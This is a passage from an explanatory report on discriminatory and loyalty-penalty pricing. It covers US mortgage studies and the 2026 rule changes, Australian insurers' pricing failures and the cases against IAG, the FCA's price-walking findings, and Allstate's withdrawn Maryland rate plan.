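Unlike the monitor and the government investigators, academic researchers usually lack inside access, so when they find that minority borrowers pay more, a lender can reply that those borrowers were riskier in ways the researchers could not see. *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022) avoided much of this problem by studying loans on which someone other than the lender carries the credit risk.

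Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders and package them for investors. In return for a fee, they guarantee each loan, which protects the lender against default. *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending*, from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, explains that the fee depends on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. The fee works as a technical price that the lender did not set and cannot inflate. Two borrowers with the same score and loan-to-value ratio should present the lender with the same credit cost, so any remaining difference in their interest rates must have another cause.

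Bartlett and colleagues found that Black and Latino borrowers paid significantly higher rates than other equally risky borrowers on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac loans and on loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA). The gap was larger in neighbourhoods with many minority residents. The researchers estimated that it cost minority borrowers more than $450 million a year. Automation had not removed the gap, since online lenders had similar gaps on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac loans and smaller ones on some FHA loans. One cause could be that lenders charge more to people who seldom shop around, but the rates alone are not enough to establish this.

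The main challenge is deciding what counts as the price. American borrowers can pay "discount points", an upfront fee, for a lower rate. Suppose a lender offers two borrowers the same choices, and one pays $3,000 upfront for a rate of 6% while the other pays nothing upfront and gets 6.25%. Comparing only their interest rates would show a gap despite the identical offers. *Do Minorities Pay More for Mortgages?* (Bhutta and Hizmo, 2020) used data on rates, points and fees together. It also found racial and ethnic gaps in rates, but differences in points offset them. Minority and white borrowers were offered the same combinations of rates and points but chose differently, perhaps because they had different amounts of cash available.

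That is a serious objection to treating the whole $450 million as discrimination, but *Do Lenders Still Discriminate?*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, attributes part of the disparity to lenders offering minority borrowers worse menus of points and rates. It proposes comparing the menus themselves, because borrowers' choices from them can make some earlier methods give false results. Overall, the evidence supports a real gap in interest rates, but the cause of that gap and the gap in total cost remain in dispute. Researchers outside the lenders did all of this work.

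### The rules in late 2026

Much of the American testing described here developed under a legal standard, disparate impact, that the federal government has now abandoned for most consumer credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in lending, and its implementing regulation had recognised disparate impact, under the name "effects test", since 1977. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, a critical account, reports that an executive order in April 2025 directed agencies to remove disparate impact from their rules and enforcement. *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, reports that the CFPB published its final rule making this change on 22 April 2026 and that the rule took effect on 21 July.

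The rule states that the Act creates no liability for disparate impact. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), another law firm's summary, notes that lenders remain liable for disparate treatment, which includes using neutral criteria as proxies for protected characteristics. Relman Colfax's proxy tests on Upstart therefore still have a clear federal purpose, but the search for a less discriminatory model has largely lost its basis in this regulation.

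The remaining rule, against disparate treatment, is awkward to apply to machine learning. It covers intentional discrimination, but a model can infer race from permitted inputs without anyone intending it, as happens with sex in the unawareness price. A lender that tests for this and keeps the inputs anyway may look more culpable than one that never tested, which could discourage testing.

Banking supervisors have also retreated, with the OCC withdrawing its 1997 credit scoring bulletin in April 2026. Relman Colfax quotes the bulletin as saying that a scoring system could be in violation if the bank could substitute a comparably predictive variable that had a less discriminatory result.

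Some other legal routes remain for challenging stand-ins. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) notes that courts may not accept the bureau's reading of the Act. Mortgages also come under the Fair Housing Act, under which the Supreme Court recognised disparate impact claims in 2015. States have their own laws too. Massachusetts argued that Earnest's use of the college default rate broke state consumer law both by violating the federal Act and by being unfair in its own right, and the new federal rule weakens only the first argument.

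States are the main regulators of insurance in the United States. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) applies to insurers that use external consumer data (information from outside the traditional insurance application) and models that rely on it. These insurers must have controls designed to determine whether their systems discriminate unfairly by race, and must correct any unfair discrimination that the state's required tests detect. The regulation originally covered life insurance and was extended to private car and health insurance on 15 October 2025, according to Willkie's *Colorado Division of Insurance Adopts Amended AI Governance Regulation* (2025).

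But Colorado has not yet specified those tests. A 2023 proposal for life insurers, the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx*, had sections on estimating race and on testing approvals, premiums and individual variables, much the same steps that a lender follows. The state never put it into force. ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*, a compliance firm's summary, explains that insurers do not have to describe any quantitative testing in their annual reports until the rules exist. Insurers can therefore meet every current reporting requirement without giving the regulator any measurement of racial disparity.

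New York's Department of Financial Services took a different approach in a July 2024 circular letter, which gives guidance on existing insurance law. The department told insurers not to use external consumer data or AI systems in underwriting or pricing unless they can establish that the results are not unfairly discriminatory. An insurer that finds a disproportionate effect on a protected group should look for a legitimate explanation. Even if it has one, it should search for a less discriminatory variable or method, which the federal credit regulation no longer gives credit card lenders a reason to do. The letter suggests measures such as the approval ratio and the standardised difference, but it lets insurers choose among them and sets no threshold like the monitor's 0.90.

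## What did Australian insurers' own checks find, and what did they miss?

Lawsuits against Insurance Australia Group (IAG), Australia's largest general insurer, have made public emails, meeting notes and budgets that insurers normally keep private. These documents show how IAG learned of a rule that had been cutting customers' discounts for more than five years, and how it then searched for similar problems.

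### A warning from consultants

In May 2019 the consulting firm Deloitte was helping IAG refund customers of HBF, a health insurer that also sold IAG's policies. Deloitte pointed out possible faults in HBF customers' discounts at a meeting, according to a February 2026 ruling by the Federal Court of Australia. An IAG manager warned in an email about the meeting that the refunds might have to cover every kind of discount. According to the court's 2023 judgment on cupping, an external provider, evidently Deloitte, had come across the problem at another insurer.

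IAG's lawyers did not yet know whether IAG's own systems had these faults, so they began meeting pricing and compliance staff, usually every week. The staff identified three issues with renewal pricing. Issue 2 was cupping, which limited how far a renewal premium could fall from the previous year's. Staff kept redefining Issues 1 and 3 as they learned more.

Emails from June 2019 suggest that even people in the pricing team were unsure how the parts of the pricing system fitted together. A senior pricing manager asked colleagues whether the target price increases in their renewal optimisation models took discounts into account. This matters because an optimiser that allows for a discount can cancel it out. The next day, after asking the compliance team what the rules required, he told colleagues that they had to log a probable breach within 24 hours and couldn't "just change the approach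 for the future".

Cupping was the easiest of the three issues to establish. IAG reported it to the regulator, ASIC, on 9 September 2019 and removed the rule later that month. On the other two, IAG's lawyers decided they did not have enough facts to judge whether the company had broken the law.

### Why customers could not see the cupping rule

An IAG subsidiary had introduced cupping in March 2014 for customers of its NRMA Insurance brand, as part of a project to simplify discounts and make them more transparent. Some of the new discounts were large, and the company wanted to limit the revenue it would lose.

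The invented home insurance customer from the start of this report had a premium of $1,600 before a 15% discount, and a floor of $1,425. IAG's system would have raised the starting premium to about $1,676, so that 15% off came to $1,425. The renewal letter would show a discount of $251, more than the $240 the customer was due, although the real saving was $175.

Some IAG staff had realised that customers who checked the sums would find them correct. The next year's calculation also used the inflated starting premium, so applying the rule once could raise a customer's premium at several renewals.

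The Federal Court of Australia found that about 1,785,000 renewals were affected, on 705,000 policies. Customers missed out on A$60.2 million of discounts, or about A$34 per affected renewal. In June 2023 the court ordered the subsidiary to pay a A$40 million penalty. Because of time limits on such cases, the penalty covered only the period from October 2015, when customers lost A$35.4 million.

The people who built IAG's rule knew that it would reduce discounts, and others involved in introducing it raised concerns. IAG had several opportunities between 2014 and 2016 to relax or remove it. But none of the committees responsible for approving it directly addressed whether customers could see its effect, and nobody told the board about the rule.

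IAG's lawyers argued that cupping was paired with a cap on increases, and that together the two rules protected customers from sudden price changes. ASIC replied that no customer could benefit from the cap in the same year that they lost money to cupping, and that IAG had introduced both rules to protect its revenue.

The judge accepted that IAG had not intended to mislead anybody, which ASIC did not dispute. She also accepted ASIC's argument that the company had deliberately designed the rule to reduce discounts. Cupping was therefore a clear case of a hidden objective. The rule worked as its designers intended, so it was not a coding error. It was also not price optimisation, because it did not use predictions about which customers would stay.

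### The Pricing Taskforce

In late 2019 IAG set up a Pricing Taskforce to look for other gaps between its promises and its prices. The Federal Court of Australia describes four workstreams:

- "Find" compared the promises in customer documents with a high-level account of how pricing worked.
- "Investigate" examined possible mismatches in detail, so that lawyers could decide whether IAG had broken the law.
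- "Fix" changed the pricing process, the documents or both, and calculated what customers had lost.
- "Remediate" compensated them.

The taskforce involved up to 300 people. A partner from the accounting firm PwC ran it at first, and the consulting firm Finity lent actuaries to IAG. In June 2022 IAG told ASIC that it had refunded about A$179 million and expected to refund A$380 million in total, on about 4 million policies. Running the programme had cost an estimated A$115 million, or about 30 cents for every dollar of expected refunds.

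A year later the estimate of refunds had grown to A$447.2 million, according to ASIC's *When the price is not right* (2023), a review of pricing promises at 11 insurers. NRMA customers had lost A$71.4 million in discounts to cupping, including taxes. Even allowing for interest, most of the refunds must therefore have been for other problems or other brands, and IAG found many broken promises once it looked for them.

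But the method only detects pricing that breaks a promise. An insurer that offered no loyalty discount and never claimed to reward loyalty could charge long-standing customers more without creating a mismatch for the "Find" team to notice. The "Fix" team could also resolve a mismatch by rewriting the documents, which would make the insurer more honest without lowering anyone's premium.

### The renewal optimisation case

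ASIC's second case against IAG concerns the optimiser. According to ASIC (2023), the three brands renewed more than one million home policies between January 2017 and December 2022.

In its amended claim, ASIC alleges that IAG used three demand models in turn. The first ran from August 2017 to January 2020, the second until September 2021 and the third until January 2023. At times, the models used the same facts that earned customers a loyalty discount, so ten years with the brand could raise a customer's price at the optimisation step before the discount reduced it.

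ASIC alleges that the models generally predicted that long-standing customers were more likely to renew, and that using these predictions gave, or may have tended to give, those customers larger percentage premium increases before the discount. The wording can be cautious because, under Australian law, a statement about the future can be misleading if the company merely lacked reasonable grounds for making it. So it matters that IAG allegedly did not know how the loyalty-related inputs affected individual premiums, and unreasonably failed to satisfy itself that they did not offset the discounts.

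In that part of the case, ASIC comes close to alleging inadequate model validation. It could win that part without proving how much extra any particular customer paid. An insurer could have looked for the effect by rerunning the optimiser with the same demand curve for every customer, as described earlier.

### IAG's defence

IAG gave its most detailed public answer in a parallel case, which three customers brought on behalf of a larger group (Supreme Court of Victoria, *Consolidated Statement of Claim*, 2025). In their *Defence* (Supreme Court of Victoria, 2025), the IAG companies deny making the promises that the customers describe. They also argue that if they did make any such promises about the future, they had reasonable grounds.

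The companies also dispute how much the demand model mattered. It used roughly 50 to 80 factors, and its output was only one input to the optimiser, along with estimates of ordinary risks and natural disasters. The price also depended on the other policies in the optimisation and on business judgement. Business rules limited price changes, and some of these limits depended on how long a customer had been with the insurer.

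Those limits could be a strong defence if they stopped the demand model from creating differences between customers' increases. For example, if the optimiser would raise a ten-year customer's premium by 20% and a newer customer's by 8%, a rule capping the ten-year customer's increase at 8% would give both the same increase. The defence does not include the size of the real limits, so outsiders cannot tell whether they had this effect.

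The number of factors is a weaker argument. One factor out of 80 can have a large effect on a prediction, and several of the others may carry the same information. Any optimiser, including one that charges loyal customers more, also bases its prices on many factors.

The companies say the demand models did not use the loyalty-related factors after 5 September 2021, the last day of the second model. But ASIC's complaint about using customers' likelihood of renewing also covers the third model, and removing tenure can leave most of a loyalty penalty in place. The judge reserved his decision in May 2026, so the claims about the optimiser remain allegations.

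IAG stopped using the disputed process for home policies under two of the brands in ASIC's case around December 2022, and under the third around November 2023.

### The report that ASIC could not use

IAG investigated its renewal pricing. In October 2019 it brought in an actuary from Finity, who documented several pricing issues for the company's lawyers. In June 2020, 13 months after Deloitte's warning, he finished the paper he described as the most involved of his five.

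In 2022 ASIC demanded any reports on how much the optimiser, or customers' willingness to pay, affected premiums, and what this meant for loyalty discounts. IAG acknowledged that the demand covered the paper but withheld it under legal professional privilege, which protects confidential communications made mainly to obtain legal advice. It later let ASIC read the paper under a confidential agreement. ASIC wanted to use the paper as evidence at trial, so it asked the court to declare that the paper was not privileged.

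The Federal Court of Australia heard that the actuary had worked in a secure room and that an outside law firm had trained him on legal privilege. IAG told him not to write on whiteboards that others could see. When he asked pricing staff for information, he did not tell them the wider reason.

ASIC argued that the paper also had ordinary business purposes, such as defining a pricing problem and helping the compliance team assess it. In February 2026 the judge sided with IAG. She found that the paper's main purpose was to explain the pricing process to IAG's lawyers, who needed that explanation before they could advise on whether the company had broken the law. One of those lawyers could not recall the compliance team ever producing its assessment.

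IAG examined at least one renewal issue in depth, but its conclusions are not public, so it would be wrong to assume that its own checks missed the optimiser. The paper might have supported or undermined ASIC's allegation that IAG did not know how its inputs affected individual customers.

Insurers have a reasonable case for legal privilege, because a company that had to hand over every candid investigation might investigate less or write less down. But privilege also prevents other people from checking the findings and makes it harder for the staff who run a model to learn from them.

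Under the test the judge applied, legal advice is not the main purpose of a document that the company would have produced anyway, so a routine validation report on the optimiser, written before anyone suspected a breach, would probably not have been privileged. Neither judge's reasons mention a separate model validation team at IAG. The work they describe was done by pricing, compliance and legal staff and by consultants.

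### Eleven insurers search their records

On 15 October 2021, ASIC announced the cupping lawsuit and told all general insurers to review their pricing. It then wrote to 11 of them, which together held 68% of the market. They had to compare promises with prices over the previous five years, correct any failures and repay customers. A senior executive at each firm had to confirm in writing that the review was satisfactory.

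The insurers tested 2,000 promises on more than 500 products and examined over 300,000 documents and 30,000 telephone calls. By June 2023 they expected to repay about A$815 million to more than 5.6 million customers.

| Insurer | Estimated refunds | Policies | Average per policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAG (two companies) | A$447.2 million | 4,254,000 | A$105 |
| RACQ | A$222.0 million | 759,000 | A$292 |
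| QBE | A$90.4 million | 746,000 | A$121 |
| Seven others | A$56.0 million | 779,000 | A$72 |

The total includes failures reported since January 2018, and some of these, such as IAG's cupping, were reported before the 2021 review. The refunds in the table also depend on each insurer's size and how thoroughly it searched, so they can't be used to rank the insurers by how badly they behaved. IAG is very large and had been searching for two years before ASIC's letter, and an insurer that searched less thoroughly would have found less to refund. Many of the insurers tested only samples, so some failures probably remain undiscovered.

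### Price floors and the order of calculation

Price floors accounted for more than A$379 million of the refunds, nearly half the total. Six of the 11 insurers found that floors had stopped customers from getting their full discounts. ASIC illustrates the problem with a $100 premium, a 10% discount and a $95 floor:

| Step | Discount first | Floor first |
|---|---|---|
| Starting premium | $100 | $100 |
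| First rule | 10% off makes it $90 | Already above $95, so no change |
| Second rule | Floor raises it to $95 | 10% off makes it $90 |
| Customer pays | $95 | $90 |

ASIC calls the first version an incorrect order and expects insurers to apply the floor before the discount. Customers then get the promised percentage off, but not necessarily a lower price. An insurer that wanted to collect $95 could raise the floor to about $105.56, take 10% off, and still charge $95.

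A reviewer can check whether that discount is genuine by pricing the same customer with and without it. If the customer would pay $105.56 without the discount, it is worth 10%. If the customer would pay $100, the insurer has raised the starting premium only for people with a discount, much as IAG's cupping rule did.

Some of the A$379 million may have come from programming mistakes, as the phrase "incorrect order" suggests, but the court found that IAG had designed its cupping rule to reduce discounts. ASIC does not divide the total between mistakes and deliberate rules. ASIC's separate case against QBE also concerns floors, but those claims are allegations. QBE's refunds in the table cover pricing failures of all kinds, so they don't show how much its floors cost customers.

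Other failures were plainly errors. One insurer's system sometimes applied the wrong no-claims discount if a decision about who was at fault in an accident changed shortly before renewal. Another left some multi-policy discount codes off home insurance policies from the start, which cost customers an estimated A$3.4 million.

Such errors can be expensive even when they serve no aim, so the size of an overcharge is a poor guide to whether anyone intended it. Insurance Business' *One data error, $12 million overcharged* (2026) reports that the regulator SIRA penalised NRMA Insurance A$479,500 for eight failures in pricing compulsory motor cover. One data error had led the insurer to overcharge 41,000 policyholders by an estimated A$12.2 million. This was about A$300 each, far more than cupping cost a customer at a typical affected renewal.

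### Why the insurers had not noticed

ASIC blamed four weaknesses in how the insurers managed their products:

- Some had no central record of their pricing promises. Their staff had to search old brochures and websites, and found promises that the company had never meant to make.
- Some had badly designed procedures or did not follow them. Responsibilities were unclear, even for something as basic as approving marketing material.
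- Teams made pricing decisions separately. At one insurer, the legal team was supposed to approve marketing that contained pricing promises, but business teams consulted it only when they already saw a problem.
- Product and pricing reviews were not thorough enough. Some product documents mentioned a discount that the insurer never intended to give, and reviewers missed it even though they had updated the documents several times.

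A validation team could have understood the demand model perfectly and still missed these problems, which are not statistical, if it didn't know what the marketing department had promised.

Poor data also limited the insurers' checks. One insurer recalculated past home insurance premiums and matched what the customer had paid in only 60% of its sample. Another had 13.5 million records of a person or system overriding the calculated premium, about 12.5 million of which gave no reason. Replication and override analysis are standard validation checks, but they are of little use with records this poor.

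Complaints were not a reliable warning either, because customers could not see how insurers had calculated their premiums. Eight of the insurers found that even employees or associates had probably not received discounts they were due.

The insurers reported more than 600 actual or suspected pricing failures after October 2021. The median time to identify one was 52 days, but 63 of the 423 reports with usable dates involved a delay of a year or more, and 35 breaches had lasted over five years. Another 181 reports are missing from these figures because they lacked a start or identification date. They may well include some of the oldest problems, which have the worst records.

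### What the review did not measure

ASIC also asked the insurers to consider whether charging new and renewing customers different prices undermined their loyalty rewards. It gave the example of a customer who gets a 15% loyalty discount, but whose premium before the discount is 20% higher than a new customer's for the same risk. If the new customer pays $1,000, the loyal customer's premium is $1,200 before the discount and $1,020 after it, which is still $20 more than the new customer pays.

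ASIC warned that insurers who use price optimisation might be breaking their loyalty promises in this way. It did not publish an estimate of how many customers were affected or how much they had overpaid. It cited an earlier inquiry by Australia's competition regulator, which found that customers renewing combined home and contents cover in 2018 paid on average 7% to 24% more than new customers. The largest loyalty discount from the main insurers in northern Australia was 17.5%. The inquiry compared average prices, so differences in risk could explain part of the gap between renewing and new customers.

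The A$815 million is therefore good evidence that insurers broke explicit promises on a large scale, but little evidence of how much optimisation cost loyal customers. When a price floor blocks a promised discount, the insurer has a definite sum to refund. To calculate a refund for optimisation, it would first have to decide what the customer would have paid under a different pricing system.

### Warnings that firms did not act on

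Some insurers had known about problems for years. ASIC found a small number of cases in which an insurer had already identified a probable pricing failure and decided to do little or nothing about it, including not repaying customers. The concerns IAG staff raised about cupping are the best-documented example, because IAG agreed to the facts in court.

ASIC makes a similar allegation against Auto & General, the company behind the Budget Direct brand. It sued the company in February 2026 over an advertised discount of up to 30%. ASIC alleges that Auto & General overcharged tens of thousands of customers by about A$3.3 million, and that the company knew of the problem as early as 2016 but did not act for years. The company has paid refunds, and ASIC is also seeking penalties.

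Insurers also ignored outside warnings. ASIC publicised missing discounts at the insurer Suncorp in 2013. In February 2015, less than a year after IAG introduced cupping, ASIC reported that minimum premiums could undermine no-claims discounts. It reminded the industry of these risks in 2017. Even after some insurers announced large refunds, others did not check whether they had the same problem.

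## Who uncovered the loyalty penalty in Britain and the United States?

In surveys for its 2019 market study, the FCA found that about 90% of British home and motor insurance customers believed first-time buyers paid less than comparable existing customers. But outsiders did not know how much more loyal customers paid, how many people were affected, or how much of the gap was explained by differences in risk, because only the insurers had the data needed to find out.

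### The 2018 review of home insurers

The FCA began with 18 home insurers and intermediaries, with help from a team of actuaries at the consulting firm Deloitte. FCA staff visited every firm and held more than 100 meetings and interviews with pricing directors, analysts and data scientists. They also asked the firms to split 2016 premiums for various types of customer into technical price, expenses and margin.

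The FCA published the results in October 2018. Firms often sold new policies for as much as 30% below cost. They generally planned to break even after two or three years by raising premiums sharply in the second and third years. Customers who had renewed many times paid well above cost on average. Those more likely to lose out included people over 65, people who paid monthly and people whose policies renewed automatically.

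Some firms had already compared the prices they charged new and renewing customers, and had often found a particularly large gap for those who had stayed longest. Many of the 18 firms had or were introducing plans to narrow the gap, though the plans varied a lot in ambition and speed. The FCA did not say whether validators, pricing analysts or somebody else had made the comparisons. Still, the comparisons are evidence that people inside the industry had found the loyalty penalty before the regulator measured it, and that the penalty continued after they found it.

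Boards seem to have known much less. The FCA thought many were "too distant from pricing decisions" to be sure that their firms treated all customers fairly. Pricing teams usually referred a decision upwards because of its effect on profit or premium income, so a change that hurt customers but had little effect on either could stay within the team. Senior managers often received reports containing graphs with little or no commentary. Some firms were cutting prices for the customers on the highest margins, but couldn't always say how many people would benefit or by how much. Three firms had no documented pricing strategy and priced to meet their business plans.

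On the day the review came out, the regulator's chief executive wrote to the heads of insurance firms. The letter, FCA (2018), told them to act immediately on any findings that applied to them and to be able to show what they had done.

### A consumer charity's complaint

A month earlier, the charity Citizens Advice had submitted a "super-complaint" to Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). Certain consumer groups have a legal right to make such complaints, and the regulator must reply publicly within 90 days. This one covered home insurance, mortgages, savings, mobile phones and broadband.

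Citizens Advice estimated that the loyalty penalty in the five markets totalled £4.1 billion a year. To work out how many people paid it, the charity commissioned a survey of 3,030 adults responsible for household bills. It combined their answers with desk research and published data from the Bank of England and the FCA. It concluded that eight in ten people were paying a significantly higher price in at least one market, and that the average penalty was £877 a year.

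Those figures are inconsistent as stated. Dividing £4.1 billion by £877 gives fewer than five million people, far short of eight in ten adults. The £877 may be the combined penalty for someone who pays it in all five markets. The £4.1 billion total looks more reliable, because the CMA also estimated about £4 billion, according to CMS Law-Now's *CMA makes recommendations in response to "loyalty penalty" super-complaint from Citizens Advice* (2018).

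The CMA's reply to the charity, *Tackling the loyalty penalty* (2018), recommended that the FCA look at ways to tackle price walking in home insurance.

Citizens Advice forced a public answer by a fixed date, though it did not prompt the FCA's review, which was nearly finished by then. The charity kept up the pressure with *Home insurance companies make 100% of their profits from the loyalty penalty*. The claim in that title is close to what the FCA's review implies. If insurers lose money on new customers and break even only after two or three years, any profit on the policies themselves has to come from people who stay longer.

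### What the market study measured

The FCA's market study covered motor insurance too, and used far more data. The regulator collected nearly 7 million home insurance records and 10 million motor records from 24 insurers and intermediaries, covering 2014 to 2018. Each year of a policy counted as a separate record. The FCA also surveyed more than 10,000 customers and matched some of their answers to what they had paid.

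For each policy, it calculated the share of the premium left after expected claims. This margin has to cover the insurer's expenses as well as its profit, so it is larger than a margin over the technical price.

| Product | Average margin of renewing customers, compared with new ones | Margin after more than 10 years, compared with similar new customers |
|---|---|---|
| Home, contents only | +21 points | +25 points |
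| Home, buildings only | +16 points | +35 points |
| Home, combined | +17 points | +34 points |
| Motor | +11 points | +25 points |

The last column comes from a regression that adjusts for characteristics such as age and automatic renewal. For a driver with expected claims of £250, a margin increase of 25 percentage points, from 15% to 40%, raises the premium from £294 to £417.

The FCA also followed individual policies from year to year. Margins rose on average at each of the first five renewals and only slightly after that, which is direct evidence of price walking. But some of the gap in the table reflects the changing mix of customers, because high-margin customers were a little more likely to renew.

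The study's most quoted finding is that 6 million policyholders paid high prices in 2018 and would have saved £1.2 billion in total, or about £200 each, if they had paid the average for their risk. The FCA counted a price as high if it was at least 50% above the market average for the same risk. About 4 million of them had home insurance and 2 million had motor insurance.

Not all of the 6 million were paying a loyalty penalty, however, since about a quarter of the home customers and nearly half of the motor customers had been with their insurer for less than four years. Customers as a whole also could not have saved £1.2 billion a year, because insurers would have raised other people's prices to recover some of the money. In its final findings, published in September 2020, the FCA forecast that its proposed ban on price walking would save customers £3.7 billion over ten years. That is £370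 million a year, less than a third of the £1.2 billion.

In December 2020 the regulator raised this forecast by £500 million, to £4.2 billion, after finding an error in its own code, according to the FCA's *General insurance pricing practices market study*. It had just criticised insurers' checks when it published the faulty model, but it corrected the error publicly.

By 2019, a majority of the insurers had added protections for potentially vulnerable customers, such as capping the age or tenure that the optimiser could use. The FCA also knew of at least two firms that had tested or launched more transparent products, including one that promised renewal prices at least as competitive as new customers' prices. These changes followed three years of published concern from the regulator, so they are weak evidence of what the firms' own reviewers would have achieved without outside pressure.

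### Direct Line's error

The ban took effect in January 2022, and in 2023 one of Britain's largest insurers, Direct Line, admitted breaking it. DirectorsTalk's *Direct Line Insurance Group renewal prices higher than they should have been* reproduces the announcement, in which the company blamed an error in how it had implemented the rules. It had miscalculated the equivalent new business price for some customers, who then paid too much to renew. It expected to refund about £30 million.

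Which?'s *Direct Line Group overcharged some car and home insurance customers* reported that the error could affect anyone who had renewed with the Direct Line, Churchill or Privilege brands since the ban began. The company did not yet know how many people it had overcharged. It agreed with the FCA to find and repay them all, under the first formal voluntary requirement any firm had accepted over the pricing rules.

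None of these sources identifies who found the error. The company had set aside half of the £30 million in its 2022 accounts, so it knew about at least part of the problem by the time it finished them. Its staff may have found the error on their own, or questions from the FCA's supervisors may have led them to it.

An error of this kind is awkward for validators because it affects the figure they would check prices against. Suppose an insurer's system calculates an equivalent new business price of £360 for a customer who would really get a quote of £340. A renewal price of £355 passes the insurer's own check but breaks the rule by £15. A validator who compared every renewal price with the system's figure would find no breaches. To find one, the validator would need an independent measure, such as real quotes obtained by entering a sample of renewing customers' details on the insurer's public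 website.

### Rate filings in the United States

The FCA examined prices that people had already paid, but American regulators can check pricing earlier. States regulate car insurance and require insurers to file rating plans, which set out the risk classes, discounts, surcharges and fees that turn a base rate into a premium. Most states also forbid insurers to charge different prices to people of similar risk, so a loyalty penalty can be illegal without a specific rule against it. A regulator who finds one in a filing may be able to stop it before any customer pays.

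The Markup (2020), a news organisation that investigates technology, reported that insurers do not always submit the full details of an algorithm unless regulators ask for them. Insurers that do submit them can have the documents kept from the public as trade secrets. New Mexico approved an Allstate filing without reviewing it, which was normal there, and officials later did not know whether the filing used predictions about which customers would stay. Louisiana's chief insurance actuary, Rich Piazza, said that insurers "don't lie; they just don't tell you" unless the regulator asks the right questions.

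Price optimisation became controversial in 2013, when Earnix, which sells pricing software, published a survey of 73 executives and pricing professionals at large insurers in the United States and Canada. It found that 45% were using the technique and another 29% planned to. Earnix had an interest in making the practice look popular. The following year the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, examined an Allstate filing in Wisconsin. The company had divided its policyholders into nearly 100,000 small segments, and the group accused it of basing prices on how customers would react to them. Allstate dismissed this as "flawed speculation".

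In November 2015 the state regulators' association, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, published a white paper on price optimisation. The Markup (2020) summarises the paper's conclusions in a companion article on its own methods. The commissioners found no agreed definition of price optimisation, but thought that many practices called this could lead insurers to charge people of similar risk different prices. For example, an insurer might charge more to customers who seldom shopped around or never complained. The commissioners suggested that states tell insurers not to adjust a person's price for how likely that person was to stay. By early 2020 at least 18 states and Washington, D.C. had issued public statements prohibiting price optimisation.

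A ban on a poorly defined technique leaves room for argument. In 2019 Allstate told Georgia's regulators that its latest plan did not use price optimisation, partly because people defined the term inconsistently. It also argued that the state should approve the plan because regulators had already approved every variable in it. Georgia rejected the plan. Even if each variable is acceptable in a claims model, an insurer can combine them to predict who will put up with a price rise. The British rule avoids this dispute by comparing two prices.

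### Allstate's plan for Maryland

The most detailed public evidence comes from car insurance rates that Allstate asked Maryland to approve in 2013, which never took effect. Allstate had built a new risk model that it considered more accurate than its old one. By that model, nearly all of its roughly 93,000 customers in the state were paying the wrong price, and more than half were paying too much.

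Moving every customer straight to the new prices would have changed some premiums by thousands of dollars, and Allstate feared that customers would leave. It therefore proposed to move each customer only part of the way. The size of each move depended partly on demand models called "retention models", which estimated how likely a customer was to stay after a given price change. Their inputs included the customer's current premium, payment method and number of past renewals.

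Maryland's regulators asked Allstate for more information and received thousands of pages, including the current, risk-based and proposed premium for every policy. They rejected the plan in May 2014. Geoffrey Cabin, the official who wrote the denial letter, objected that Allstate was not limiting price increases equally for customers of similar risk, and criticised the retention algorithm.

Maryland's regulators found the problem before it cost anyone money, but other states could easily have missed their decision. Allstate withdrew the plan after receiving the letter, so Maryland's public database lists it as "withdrawn" rather than "disapproved", and the letter was missing from the public record. In February 2015 Allstate told Louisiana that no state had disapproved the new method. When reporters from The Markup first asked Maryland for the letter, officials told them it did not exist.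 Sankin (2019) requested it in *Allstate Rate Filing Decision Letters*, under the state's public information law.

The Markup then analysed the filing with Consumer Reports (2020), a non-profit organisation that tests products. Using 92,722 policies, they first fitted a regression that predicted each proposed premium from the customer's current premium and the new risk-based one. An extra dollar on the current premium added 94 cents to the prediction, while an extra dollar on the risk-based premium added only 12 cents. The proposed premiums therefore mostly followed what customers were already paying. The regression's errors also revealed a small cluster of customers with unusually large increases.

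| Proposed change | Share of customers | Size of change |
|---|---|---|
| Decrease or no change | 52.5% | No more than 0.5% off |
| Small increase | 45.5% | Up to about 5% |
| Large increase | 2.0% | 9.5% to 20% |

To find out what separated the groups, the analysts trained a small decision tree on 80% of the policies and tested it on the rest. It classified 99.69% of the test policies correctly. A tree that never predicted a large increase could still have been right 98% of the time, but this one identified 356 of the 366 large increases in the test data, which is strong evidence that it had found the real pattern. With about 200 exceptions, customers faced the large increases if they were paying more than $1,883.97 for six months and their price under the new risk model was at least $381 higher. Other customers due an increase got about 5% at most.

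The Markup called the result a "suckers list" of big spenders. The examples below, from its two articles, suggest the label fits some of the customers better than others. The risk-based prices for the two men are approximate.

| Customer | Current premium | Risk-based premium | Proposed premium | Proposed minus risk-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 32 | $2,617 | $3,185 | $3,140 | −$45 |
| Man, 32 | $814 | $992 | $854 | −$138 |
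| Woman, 45 | $1,500 | $693 | $1,497 | +$804 |

Both men were due an increase of about 22%, but the first would have got 20% and the second 5%. Maryland objected to this unequal treatment. Yet both men would have paid less than Allstate's estimate of the right price for them. The woman would have paid more than twice Allstate's estimate of the right price for her. She was one of the majority of customers who were due a reduction, on average $218 for six months. Allstate planned to give these customers an average of $2.46. The missing reductions would have totaled more than $10.5 million in the first six months, and they are a more serious finding than the 20% increases.

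Allstate declined to answer detailed questions. It said that its rating plans complied with the law, that the Maryland proposal was meant to minimise disruption for customers, and that the reporting was misleading because the plan was never used. It did not dispute any specific part of the statistical analysis, although it had received the analysis and code about three months before publication.

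Allstate had defended its method to other regulators by arguing that a formula was more consistent than insurers' earlier ad hoc judgements, and that its rate changes did no harm because the increases and decreases balanced out. Phasing in a new price protects some people from a sudden large increase, but the Maryland plan allowed increases of up to 20% and decreases of no more than 0.5%. Over six months, the decreases would have added up to about $120,000, and the 1,831 large increases alone to at least $325,000. The plan would therefore have raised Allstate's revenue from these customers unless many of them left.

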